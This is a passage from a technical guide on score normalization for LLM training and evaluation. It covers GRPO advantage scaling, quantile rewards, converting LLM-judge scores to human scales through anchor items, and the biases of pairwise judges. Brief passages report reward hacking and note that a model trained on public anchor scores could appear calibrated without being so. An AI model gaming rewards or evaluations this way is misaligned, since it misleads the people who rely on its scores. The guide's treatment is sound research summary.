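| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
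| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |

Division doubles the advantages in the evenly split group but triples them in the other two. Very hard and very easy prompts therefore gain weight relative to prompts of medium difficulty, by a factor of 1.5 in this example. The factor grows with group size and is about 4 when one answer out of 64 is correct.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias. Starting from the aim of maximizing the average reward over all prompts, they show that the standard deviation does not appear in the resulting formula. A practitioners' guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), makes the stronger claim that prompts whose answers nearly all receive the same reward have larger advantages than evenly split ones. This is true of the one answer that differs from the rest, but not of the group as a whole. Dividing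 by the standard deviation makes the mean squared advantage exactly 1 in every group whose rewards are not all equal.

If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, their typical size equals it, so prompts with more disagreement count for more. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is also the size of the training update. GRPO divides by it, and Dr. GRPO, the alternative proposed by Liu, Chen and colleagues, does not. DAPO, another common method, discards the groups where it is zero.

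Division can do more damage when the rewards come from a judge or a reward model. If noise gives eight equally good answers scores from 7.01 to 7.08, their advantages are the same as if the scores had been 1 to 8. The model then learns from the noise as strongly as from real differences in quality.

### Alternatives to GRPO

Dr. GRPO still subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also drops GRPO's division by the length of each answer, which made the penalty per word smaller for long wrong answers. In tests on math problems, it produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO without losing accuracy. But Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both divisions at once, and the wrong answers probably got shorter because of the change to the length division, so these results are little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

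Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, replace the group's standard deviation with that of the whole batch, which contains the answers to all the prompts in one training step. Their method has two versions. The simpler one works with a single answer per prompt and computes a z-score over the batch. A prompt offset then stays in the advantage and adds noise. For more complex tasks, they first subtract the group mean:

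advantage = (reward − group mean) / batch standard deviation

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation rescales all the advantages in a training step by the same factor, so it affects only the size of the step. Like any dataset-wide scaling, it does not give some prompts more weight than others.

In a test on chat prompts, the simpler version scored 46.7 with one answer per prompt, and GRPO scored 46.8 with four. The largest difference appeared when Hu and colleagues trained on only 30 competition problems. The model trained with GRPO solved 95% of these, but it solved none of the following year's problems in a single attempt and 0.4% in 16 attempts. With batch normalization, the model solved 71% of the training problems, and it solved 2.5% of the new ones in a single attempt and 40% in 16. This is strong evidence that GRPO overfitted, but few developers would train on 30 problems. With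 a larger set of math problems, GRPO led by 73% to 72% on a test of the same kind and trailed by about one to two points on two harder tests.

On tasks that require a model to use Python tools, the version with the group mean averaged 24.1% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for GRPO. The two methods also used different penalties for moving away from the original model, so normalization may not explain the whole gain.

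Other comparisons found smaller or more conditional effects. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy and hard math problems. On the easy problems, the models soon gave nearly identical answers and the standard deviation of the rewards dropped. Dividing by it then made training unstable, and removing the division helped. On the hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and removing the division made little difference. The standard deviation was calculated over the whole batch, so even a batch-wide value can become too small when almost every answer is correct.

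In a second test, Liu, Liu and colleagues subtracted the group mean from each score, then divided by the standard deviation of either the group or the batch. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked clearly better. This agrees with the recommendation in *REINFORCE++*, whose first author, Jian Hu, also took part in this comparison.

The French company Mistral found no such advantage. *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on its first reasoning model, compares normalization within each group, normalization within part of a batch, and no normalization. Neither test results nor the growth in answer length differed significantly among the three. The training data may explain this. Mistral's researchers had removed problems that earlier models almost always or never solved, which reduced the pool of correctly formatted math problems from 501,000 to 38,000. They also discarded groups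 in which all the answers were right or all were wrong. Division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, which matters less when few of them remain.

### Quantile rewards

Centering and z-scores correct only the mean and the spread of a prompt's scores. A quantile reward keeps nothing but an answer's position among other answers to the same prompt:

quantile reward = share of reference answers to the same prompt that score no higher

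The reference answers come from the model before training. If 17 of 20 reference answers score no higher than a new answer, the new answer's quantile reward is 0.85, whether the scores on that prompt run from 2 to 5 or from −80 to −10. Any increasing transformation of one prompt's scores leaves its quantile rewards unchanged, so quantile rewards remove both prompt offsets and uneven steps in the scale.

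*InfAlign* (2024) uses this idea to train a model for the method that will produce its final answers, such as choosing the best of several samples. If ties are negligible, the quantile rewards of answers from the original model are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever the reward model. A second transformation then adapts these rewards to the chosen method. In the experiments, quantile rewards also reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model, plausibly because even an extremely high score becomes a quantile reward of at most 1.

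Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the even spread to solve a mathematical problem. Suppose training should raise the reward without moving the model too far from its original behavior. The ideal new probability of answer y to prompt x is then

new probability = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z(x)

The constant β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Z(x) depends on the rewards of every possible answer. With normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a useful estimate of it would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoid estimating Z(x) by comparing two answers to the same prompt, so that it cancels just as a prompt offset does.

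With quantile rewards, Z(x) is the same for every prompt:

Z = β × (e^(1/β) − 1)

For β = 0.1, the partition function is about 2,203. QRPO can compute this value, so it can learn from single answers. A given β also imposes a comparable penalty in different fields, because the rewards always run from 0 to 1.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO and two other methods, training 225 models with each. On programming problems, solutions passed 32.7% of the tests with QRPO and 30.2% with DPO, up from 20.9% before training. In chat comparisons adjusted for answer length, QRPO led clearly in one of four settings, led narrowly in two and tied in one. These experiments compare entire training methods, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the quantiles.

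Quantiles also lose detail. With n reference answers, a quantile can take only n + 1 values, and an answer that beats all the references gets a 1 whether it is slightly or vastly better. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference answers. One to three were enough when the training answers came from a stronger model, probably because most of those answers beat the references. When the training answers came from the original model, more references improved the results.

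### Which scheme suits which decision

The table assumes that the same rater or model scores every response. Otherwise, differences in severity need a separate correction.

| Decision | Suitable scheme | What the scheme discards |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best response to one prompt | None | Nothing |
| Keep the best 30% of one dataset | Raw scores, preferably from a model trained on correct prompt means | Nothing, so prompt offsets also remain |
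| Keep the same number of responses to every prompt | Ranks within each prompt | Quality differences between prompts |
| Keep 30% of each of several datasets | Quantiles within each dataset | Quality differences between datasets |
| Apply one standard to several datasets | One raw cut-off, checked against human ratings from each dataset | Nothing, so the share kept can vary widely |
| Combine several reward models to choose within a prompt | Centering each model's scores by prompt | Each model's prompt means |
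| Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards | Subtracting the group mean, then dividing by the batch's standard deviation or not at all | The average reward on each prompt |
| Training on reward scores whose scale varies between prompts | Quantiles by prompt | The prompt's level and the size of the gaps between its responses |

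## Linking scores through shared anchor items

Normalizing scores by rater, prompt or dataset makes them comparable across groups only if the responses in each group are equally good on average. Shared anchor items remove the need for this assumption. If two raters, two judges or two versions of a judge score the same responses, the paired scores show how to convert one scale to the other.

The idea comes from educational testing. Exam boards use several versions of a test to stop questions from leaking, and some versions turn out harder than others. Albano (2016), in *equate Package Vignette*, distinguishes two kinds of correction. Equating makes scores interchangeable when both versions follow the same specifications. Linking applies to less similar tests and makes their scores comparable but not interchangeable. Equating also requires that both versions measure the same thing equally reliably,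 and that one conversion fits every group of test takers. An LLM judge and a human rater rarely meet these conditions, so converting between their scales is usually linking.

### One set of anchors, five conversions

Suppose a judge and a human both score five anchor items, P to T. The judge's scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The human scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.83, and the two sets correlate at 0.8.

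| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Human score | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Mean shift | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Linear conversion | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Linear regression | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Monotone regression | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Equipercentile matching | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

A mean shift adds the difference between the means, here −2, to each of the judge's scores. This corrects the judge's leniency but leaves their spread half as wide as that of the human's scores.

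Linear conversion matches the standard deviation too:

converted score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (judge's score − judge mean)

For these anchors, that is 2 × score − 9.

Linear regression also fits a straight line, but it minimizes squared error. Its slope is the ratio of standard deviations times the correlation, or 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so it pulls predictions toward the mean. It is also not symmetric: it converts the judge's 9 to 8.2, but a regression from human to judge scores converts 8.2 back to 8.3 rather than 9. Equating requires a symmetric conversion, which the formula with standard deviations provides.

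Monotone, or isotonic, regression fits the best curve that never falls. The human scored P above Q and the judge scored Q above P, so the method gives both the average of the human scores, 2.5. It does the same with R and S.

Equipercentile matching gives each score the human score with the same percentile:

converted score = G⁻¹(F(judge's score))

F is the share of the judge's scores at or below a given value, and G is the same share for the human's scores. The judge's lowest score becomes the human's lowest, the judge's second lowest becomes the human's second lowest, and so on.

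If the judge later gives a new response an 8, the five methods convert it to 6, 7, 6.6, 5 and 6. With a pass mark of 6.5, the response passes under two of them. The two curves can fit a judge whose steps are uneven, but they need more anchors than a straight line does. Albano notes that equipercentile matching estimates a separate value for every point on the scale. In this example, a single response, T, determines what every future 9 becomes.

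### The same histogram, different scores

Equipercentile matching never uses the information about which human score belongs to which response. It matches distributions, whereas regression matches responses.

Researchers often measure the gap between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of equal size, this is the average absolute difference between scores of the same rank. The judge's raw scores are 2.4 points from the human distribution. Equipercentile matching reduces this distance to 0, but the converted scores still differ from the human scores for individual responses by 1.2 points on average.

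If a second judge gave responses P to T the scores 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2, its histogram would be identical to the human's, and the distance between them would be 0 without any conversion. But the judge would disagree with the human on every response, and its scores would correlate with the human's at −0.68.

Fine-tuning can give real LLM judges a human-like spread of scores without making them agree much more with human scores. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, fine-tuned three open models to judge health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The spread of the judges' scores rose from 32% to 107% of the spread of human scores, but their correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

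A correct average is even weaker evidence that scores are comparable. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* tests 33 judge setups against 4,501 workers' ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks, on a scale from 1 to 9. After monotone regression, every setup with nearly complete scores had an average within 0.003 points of the workers' average. The converted scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Some of the unexplained variance is noise, because only one worker rated each response.

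Matching averages did not correct the pass rate either. Workers gave 61.1% of the responses a 7 or more, the mark for acceptable work. When the researchers applied this mark to the converted scores, the pass rate was typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Suppose workers give half the responses with a certain judge score a 5 and the other half an 8. The conversion turns that judge score into 6.5, so all of these responses fail, although half should pass. Converting the judge's score directly into a probability of passing reduced the error to at most 0.1 points, but so did predicting the same probability for every response without using a judge.

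### Thirty-two conversations

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) propose a fixed anchor set that anyone can use to convert a new judge's scores. They started with 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers. Each conversation has a success score based on a survey the strangers answered afterward. Four models then scored the conversations from 0 to 10, using audio or transcripts.

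To choose the anchors, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of a given size and kept the one that gave the smallest average Wasserstein distance between converted and human scores. They left out the judge they would later test the set on. The table shows the average distance on conversations outside the anchor set, apparently in points on the ten-point scale.

| Conversion | 8 random | 8 selected | 32 random | 32 selected | 128 random | 128 selected |
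|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Linear regression | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Matching mean and standard deviation | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Line with the smallest Wasserstein distance | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Selecting the anchors helped most with small sets and made almost no difference with 128 anchors. Züfle and colleagues recommend using their selected set of 32 anchors and matching the mean and standard deviation of the scores, which takes only a simple formula.

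Linear regression did badly because the judges' scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.32 with the human scores. With a correlation that low, regression moves nearly every score close to the average, so the resulting distribution is much too narrow. Matching the standard deviation restores the spread but doesn't make the individual scores more accurate. If two sets of scores have the same mean, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of r, their mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − r), which is 1.36σ² when r = 0.32. Giving every conversation the average human score has an error of only σ². The converted scores are therefore suitable for comparing distributions, but they are less accurate than the human average as estimates for single conversations.

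The researchers then applied the same conversions to 200 new conversations, in which callers booked or changed flights with one of four AI systems or a human agent. For overall success, the average distance between two judges' distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29 with the recommended method. Some of this drop may be due to compression, because the human scores in the anchor set have a standard deviation of less than one point out of ten, and converting any two judges' scores to so narrow a range brings them closer. The judges were also poor at telling good calls from bad ones. They agreed with human raters about which of two calls handled the task better in 38% to 65% of cases, while always picking the shorter call would have matched the human raters in 65%.

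### Quantile matching on five datasets

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 conversion methods on a larger scale. It proposes streaming quantile matching, which is equipercentile matching with running counts. Each new human label updates the two distributions, so the conversion is available from the start and improves as labels arrive.

GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B scored chatbot responses and news summaries from five datasets, all with human scores on a five-point scale. The test set was 30% of the data. The table shows median results for some of the methods, with the figures for raw scores calculated from the reported improvements.

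| Conversion | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Weighted average of the nearest anchors' human scores | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Monotone regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Quantile matching came closest to the human distribution, which it is designed to match. On individual scores, linear regression was within 0.02 points of quantile matching and matched slightly more human scores exactly. Any conversion of single scores on a five-point scale consists of five numbers, so a sophisticated method has little room to do better.

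A few hundred labels were enough. Stopping after 200 labels typically gave results 5% to 6% worse than the best point in the same run, and stopping after 100 gave results about 9% worse. These fixed limits beat five rules for detecting when a conversion had stopped improving. For methods that fit all their data at once, using ten times as many labels reduced error by only 4.3%.

No method did well on BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own rubric. A judge's 4 may correspond to a human 3 under one rubric and a 5 under another, and a single conversion can only average the two. Subasic and colleagues therefore recommend a separate conversion for each task or criterion. However, their target was an average error over all five datasets, so the methods could also have missed it on BiGGen Bench because the human scores there were unusually noisy.

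### What a conversion cannot restore

The median rank correlation between judge and human scores in this comparison was 0.49 both before and after conversion. A nondecreasing conversion cannot reverse the judge's order, and it cannot break the judge's ties because it gives equal scores the same output.

Conversions can lose resolution. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three LLM judges scored diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts. A monotone regression fitted to 330 expert scores raised the judges' scores. Because the maximum was still 5, the scores then covered a narrower range, and the judges agreed with one another much more closely.

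Recovering lost distinctions requires more information than the score. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, use the judge's written evaluation. They convert the text to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and fit

predicted human score = weights · embedding + weight × judge's score + constant

Two responses with the same score can now receive different predictions if the judge wrote different things about them. The researchers tested this with two small judges, Prometheus 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on OpenAI's summary ratings and on HelpSteer2. They used about 860 human ratings of summaries and 2,000 from HelpSteer2 for training.

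| Data and judge | Squared error, judge's score | Squared error, prediction | Squared error, constant | Rank correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Prometheus | 6.35 | 2.63 | 2.87 | 0.32, 0.29 |
| Summaries, Llama | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 0.21, 0.18 |
| HelpSteer2, Prometheus | 2.23 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 0.15, 0.24 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 2.19 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 0.19, 0.24 |

The prediction cut the error by 36% to 59%, but giving every response the average human rating produced most of that reduction. Using the text improved the ranking of responses on HelpSteer2 and slightly worsened it on summaries. Any claim that a conversion reduces error therefore needs a comparison with a constant rating, which is not among the 17 methods that Subasic and colleagues tested.

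### Choosing the anchors

The number of anchors needed depends on the conversion. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of a mean shift is 0.9 points with five anchors, 0.35 with 32 and 0.2 with 100. All converted scores share this error, so scoring thousands more responses does not reduce it. Sunkavalli got most of the benefit of a constant correction with ten essays.

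Fitting a curve takes many more anchors than fitting a straight line. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, simulated a judge by distorting GPT-4's scores along a curve, then compared how well a straight line and a flexible neural network corrected them. With 100 anchors, the two had similar errors and the line matched the score distribution better. With 1,500, the network's average error was 0.32 points and the line's was 0.36, a small gain for 15 times as many labels. Monotone regression also needs varied scores. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that monotone regression overfit the anchors when the judges' combined scores took only a few distinct values, while a curve with two parameters still worked.

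When anchors are scarce, an analyst can pull a new conversion estimate toward the average of earlier ones. NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), a US measurement association's publication list, summarizes a study of this method in educational testing by Kim, Livingston and Lewis. With samples of 50 or fewer, the method made results more accurate for a test version of ordinary difficulty, but less accurate for one much harder than its predecessor.

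Anchors should cover the whole range of quality, because a line fitted to scores between 6 and 8 gives little information about a score of 3. But choosing responses because people scored them very high or very low will exaggerate the slope, since those human scores are extreme partly by chance. Choosing anchors across the range of the judge's scores avoids this.

Answers known to be correct or incorrect can anchor the ends of a scale if the judge can tell them apart. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges without access to the answer key gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and incorrect ones 2.32. If these averages are set to 1 and 0, an answer rated 3.1 lies at (3.1 − 2.32) / 1.59, or about 0.5. If the averages were only 0.3 points apart, an error of 0.3 points in one rating would span the entire scale. In the paper's main analysis, judges saw the key when rating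 the anchors but not when rating the other answers. This is a weakness because a judge may use the scale differently when it can see the key.

The anchors also need the same mix of prompts as the later work. Suppose a judge scores poems two points too high and tax answers correctly. An anchor set with equal numbers of each gives a correction of −1, which leaves poems one point too high and makes tax answers one point too low. If all the later work is about tax, the correction makes correct scores wrong. Fitting the conversion separately for each type of prompt reveals the problem if there are enough anchors of each type.

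Putting judges' scores on a human scale requires human scores on the anchors. Two judges can be linked through responses that no person has scored, but they may agree because both prefer long or well-formatted answers. Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that judges' scores alone cannot rule this out. Mukherjee and colleagues tested five judges on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The judges' scores for linguistic acceptability correlated with one another at 0.36, as did people's scores with one another, but the correlation between judges' and people's scores was only 0.21.

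If a public anchor set and its human scores enter a model's training data, the model may reproduce those scores and seem to need no correction, however it scores new work. Keeping the anchors private delays this, and regularly replacing some of them limits the damage. The old and new anchors have to overlap for a while so that the same judge can score both. Each replacement adds error. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2 points, a chain of four links has a standard error of 0.4 points.

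### Anchoring vignettes

Sometimes raters cannot score the same items. In a survey, for example, each person may rate their own health or political influence, which nobody else can rate in the same way. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) address this problem in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people. Every respondent rates these people on the same scale they use for themselves.

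In its simplest form, the correction places each self-rating between the same person's ratings of two vignettes:

corrected rating = (self-rating − low vignette) / (high vignette − low vignette)

Suppose one respondent rates the two vignettes 2 and 6 and themselves 4, which gives a corrected rating of 0.5. Another rates the vignettes 5 and 9 and themselves 6, which gives 0.25. The second respondent has a higher self-rating but a lower corrected rating. A version of this correction that makes fewer assumptions records only whether a self-rating is below, equal to or above each vignette.

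King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party, reported less say than the Chinese. Respondents also rated the say of people in five vignettes. Everyone in the vignettes lacked clean drinking water, but their political influence ranged from that of a woman whose candidate was about to win an election to that of a man who could not vote and suffered in silence. Comparing respondents' self-ratings with their vignette ratings put the Mexicans above the Chinese. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of the man who suffered in silence.

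The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the same quality. The study *Slipping anchor* proposes tests of both.

Anchor items for raters and judges depend on similar assumptions. Listeners who had learned the word "anchor" violated the first assumption by scoring the muffled anchor recordings lower when they stood out. The common set of English sentence pairs for translation evaluators also depends on this assumption. The second assumption fails if one judge scores an anchor for accuracy and another scores it for style. Converting their scores then adjusts for a difference in severity when the judges actually disagree about what counts as quality, and the error affects every converted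 score.

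## Ratings compared with rankings

Every correction so far assumes that raters' scales differ in a particular way, such as by a constant, a linear function or a curve that can be estimated from enough anchor items. A common view is that if raters use their scales arbitrarily, only each rater's ordering of the items can be trusted. Researchers who hold this view collect rankings or comparisons instead of ratings, or keep only the order from ratings they already have.

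This view has some practical support. Distorting a rater's scale doesn't change that rater's ranking as long as higher scores stay higher, and trying to undo the distortion can do harm. John Langford, program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, wrote: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." Wang and Shah quote this remark but prove that scores contain usable information beyond the ranking, even when nothing is known about the raters' scales.

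### A rule that beats a coin flip

Suppose two items have unknown values, and a coin flip decides which of two raters scores which item. The first rater's scale is a function f₁ that turns values into scores, and the second rater's is f₂. The scales can have any shape, as long as each rater would give the better item a higher score. The task is to say which item is better.

When each rater has seen only one item, a method that uses only rankings has to guess which item is better, and is right half the time. Choosing the item with the higher score can be just as bad. If the items' true values lie between 0 and 1 and only the second rater adds 1 to them, the second rater's item always has the higher score, whether or not it is better. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing for every pair of rating scales.

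A rule with some randomness does. It chooses the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(gap)) / 2

The gap is the difference between the two scores, and w is any function that rises with the gap but stays below 1, such as gap / (1 + gap). *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (Wang and Shah, 2020) gives an example with two items of value 4 and 7. The first rater would score them 1 and 5, and the second 6 and 8.

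| Rater of the better item | Score of the better item | Score of the worse item | Gap | Chance of choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 8 | 1 | 7 | 94% |
| First | 5 | 6 | 1 | 25% |

Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 59% of the time. Always choosing the higher score would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, so it would be right 50% of the time.

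The proof is short. Let x₁ be the value of the better item and x₂ the value of the worse one. The better item's lead over the other is one of two numbers, depending on the coin flip:

d = f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)

d′ = f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₂)

The sum d + d′ is [f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂)] + [f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂)]. Both brackets are positive because each rater prefers the better item, so d > −d′. Let h(d) be the chance that the rule chooses an item with a lead of d, where a negative lead means the item is behind. This chance rises with d, and h(d) + h(−d) = 1 because the rule always chooses one of the two items. Therefore h(d) > h(−d′) = 1 − h(d′), so h(d) + h(d′) > 1, and the average of h(d) and h(d′) is more than 1/2.

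If the better item leads under one assignment and trails under the other, it leads by more than it trails. In the example, it leads by 7 or trails by 1.

The gain can be tiny. If the values are 0.4 and 0.5 and the second rater adds 10 to everything, the better item leads by 10.1 or trails by 9.9, depending on which rater scores it, and the rule is right 50.04% of the time. In Wang and Shah's simulations with values between 0 and 1, the rule was right about 54.5% of the time when one rater added 1 to every score. The rule protects against arbitrary scales but loses much accuracy when the scales are good. When both raters reported the true values, it was right about 62% of the time, while choosing the higher score would have been right every time.

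The result also depends on assigning the items to raters at random. If an organizer always gave the better item to the first rater in the example, the rule would be right only 25% of the time. The guarantee holds on average over both assignments, not for a particular pair of scores such as 6 and 5.

The usual methods can fail even with many raters. Suppose half the raters score one item and half score the other, as when a company shows each visitor one of two web designs. Comparing the means can be no better than guessing, because one rater with an extreme scale can determine which mean is higher. Comparing the medians can also fail. A method that always beats guessing is to pair the raters at random across the two items, apply the randomized rule to each pair and take a majority vote. For longer lists in which each rater scores two items, Wang and Shah also prove that a version of the rule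 beats every method that uses only rankings, provided that all true orders are equally likely beforehand.

The theorem shows that scores can add information to rankings, but it does not justify averaging raw scores. It also assumes that people's scores agree with their own rankings. Wang and Shah warn that this assumption may fail in crowdsourced tasks where workers spend little time on each question, and that rankings are often quicker to collect there.

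### Translations side by side

Experiments are needed to determine whether people judge better by comparing. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators evaluate pairs of translation systems of similar quality in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, or only saying which of two was better. The same three people judged each translation under all three methods.

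| | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's α), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's α), English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked consistently, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked consistently, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
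| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

The clearest benefit is consistency. When two translations contain the same error, an annotator who sees them separately may mark it in one and miss it in the other, which creates a false difference in quality. Consistency also rose for pairs of systems that the annotators had not seen side by side, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% for English–German. However, the annotators marked single translations in 2023 and did the other tasks in 2024, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

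Agreement between annotators was low under every method. It was highest when they marked errors in two translations side by side, which still gives each translation its own score. These scores did not depend much on which translation was shown alongside. GPT-4's English–German translations received nearly the same average score in two different pairings. Seeing a second translation can therefore help people rate the first.

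Song and colleagues estimate that asking raters only to choose the better of two translations cost about a third less than asking them to mark errors in single translations. For Chinese–English, all three methods picked the same winner in each of the five pairs of systems. For English–German, the choice-only method reversed one pair, but the difference between those two systems was not statistically significant. Someone who needs only a ranking of systems can therefore save money by using simple choices, but won't learn what is wrong with the translations.

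### LLM judges are easier to mislead with pairs

Comparing answers can also draw attention to differences that should not count. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that LLM judges favored long answers and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compared two answers than when they scored each one separately. They proposed having the judge reason about each answer separately before choosing.

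Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. They recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, then told a language model to make the losing response sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. The rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences in direct comparisons but only 9% of those based on separate scores from 1 to 7. Some reversals may have been justified, since a rewritten answer can be clearer than the original.

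A second experiment avoids this problem by using formatting rules that a program can check. When both responses followed all the rules and differed only in style, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

Frequent ties are correct here, but a judge that gave everything a 7 would produce them too. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also tested responses that broke one, two or three rules. Without the change in style, both methods usually identified the better response. When the worse response was more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially for responses that broke only one or two rules, while separate scores remained about as accurate as before. The separate scores were therefore resistant to style but still sensitive to quality, at least for rules as clear as these. The judges date from 2024,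 and newer models may be harder to mislead.

For less clear-cut qualities, it is harder to know whether a judge that picks a winner has detected a real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the two judges' average scores for paired responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Yet for half of the questions, the judges chose the same winner in at least about 95% of repeated comparisons. Either they had a consistent bias, or they detected a difference that their scores were too coarse to express. Both happen, since Landesberg found that direct comparison correctly resolved most but not all ties between separate scores.

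### What comparisons leave out

A comparison shows which of two responses is better, but not how good either one is. A response with a quality of 5 can win its comparison just as one with a quality of 8 can. Even if every response to a medical question is dangerous, one of them still ranks first. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt also can't show how responses to different prompts compare, unless raters compare some responses across prompts as well.

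A win rate depends on the opponent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a system with a score of 0 wins 73% of its comparisons with an opponent at −1 and 27% with an opponent at 1. In practice, changing the opponent also changes the order of the systems, which would not happen if judges followed the model exactly. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked 20 language models by their win rates against each of the 20 in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in every list.

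One reason is that judges' preferences can be intransitive, meaning that they prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. Separate scores for three responses cannot form such a circle. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo had intransitive preferences on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models were compared, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. Smaller inconsistencies also matter. When GPT-4-Turbo judged its own answers against GPT-4o's, each model won 50% of comparisons, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If these preferences were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

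Comparing every model with every other makes the ranking depend less on a single opponent, but 20 models then require 190 pairings instead of 19. In Xu and colleagues' test, this method raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 0.950 to 0.964 after a correction for answer length.

### A fixed reference response

To reduce the number of comparisons, many benchmarks compare every model's answers with those of a single reference model. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as the reference on 750 prompts and compared each resulting ranking with one based on all possible pairings.

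The strongest and weakest models made poor references. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat all the others on about 500 prompts, and those results gave no information about how the others compared. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 had a Kendall's τ of 0.82 with the full ranking, compared with 0.96 for the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model.

Even with a good reference model, many comparisons are uninformative. A prompt helps to separate two models only if their results against the reference differ. If one model does better on 55% of the prompts where they differ, a standard test needs 617 of those prompts to detect its lead reliably. With o3 as the reference, only 45% of prompts were informative on average, so the benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts in total. With o3 Mini, the most informative reference, it would still need about 1,010.

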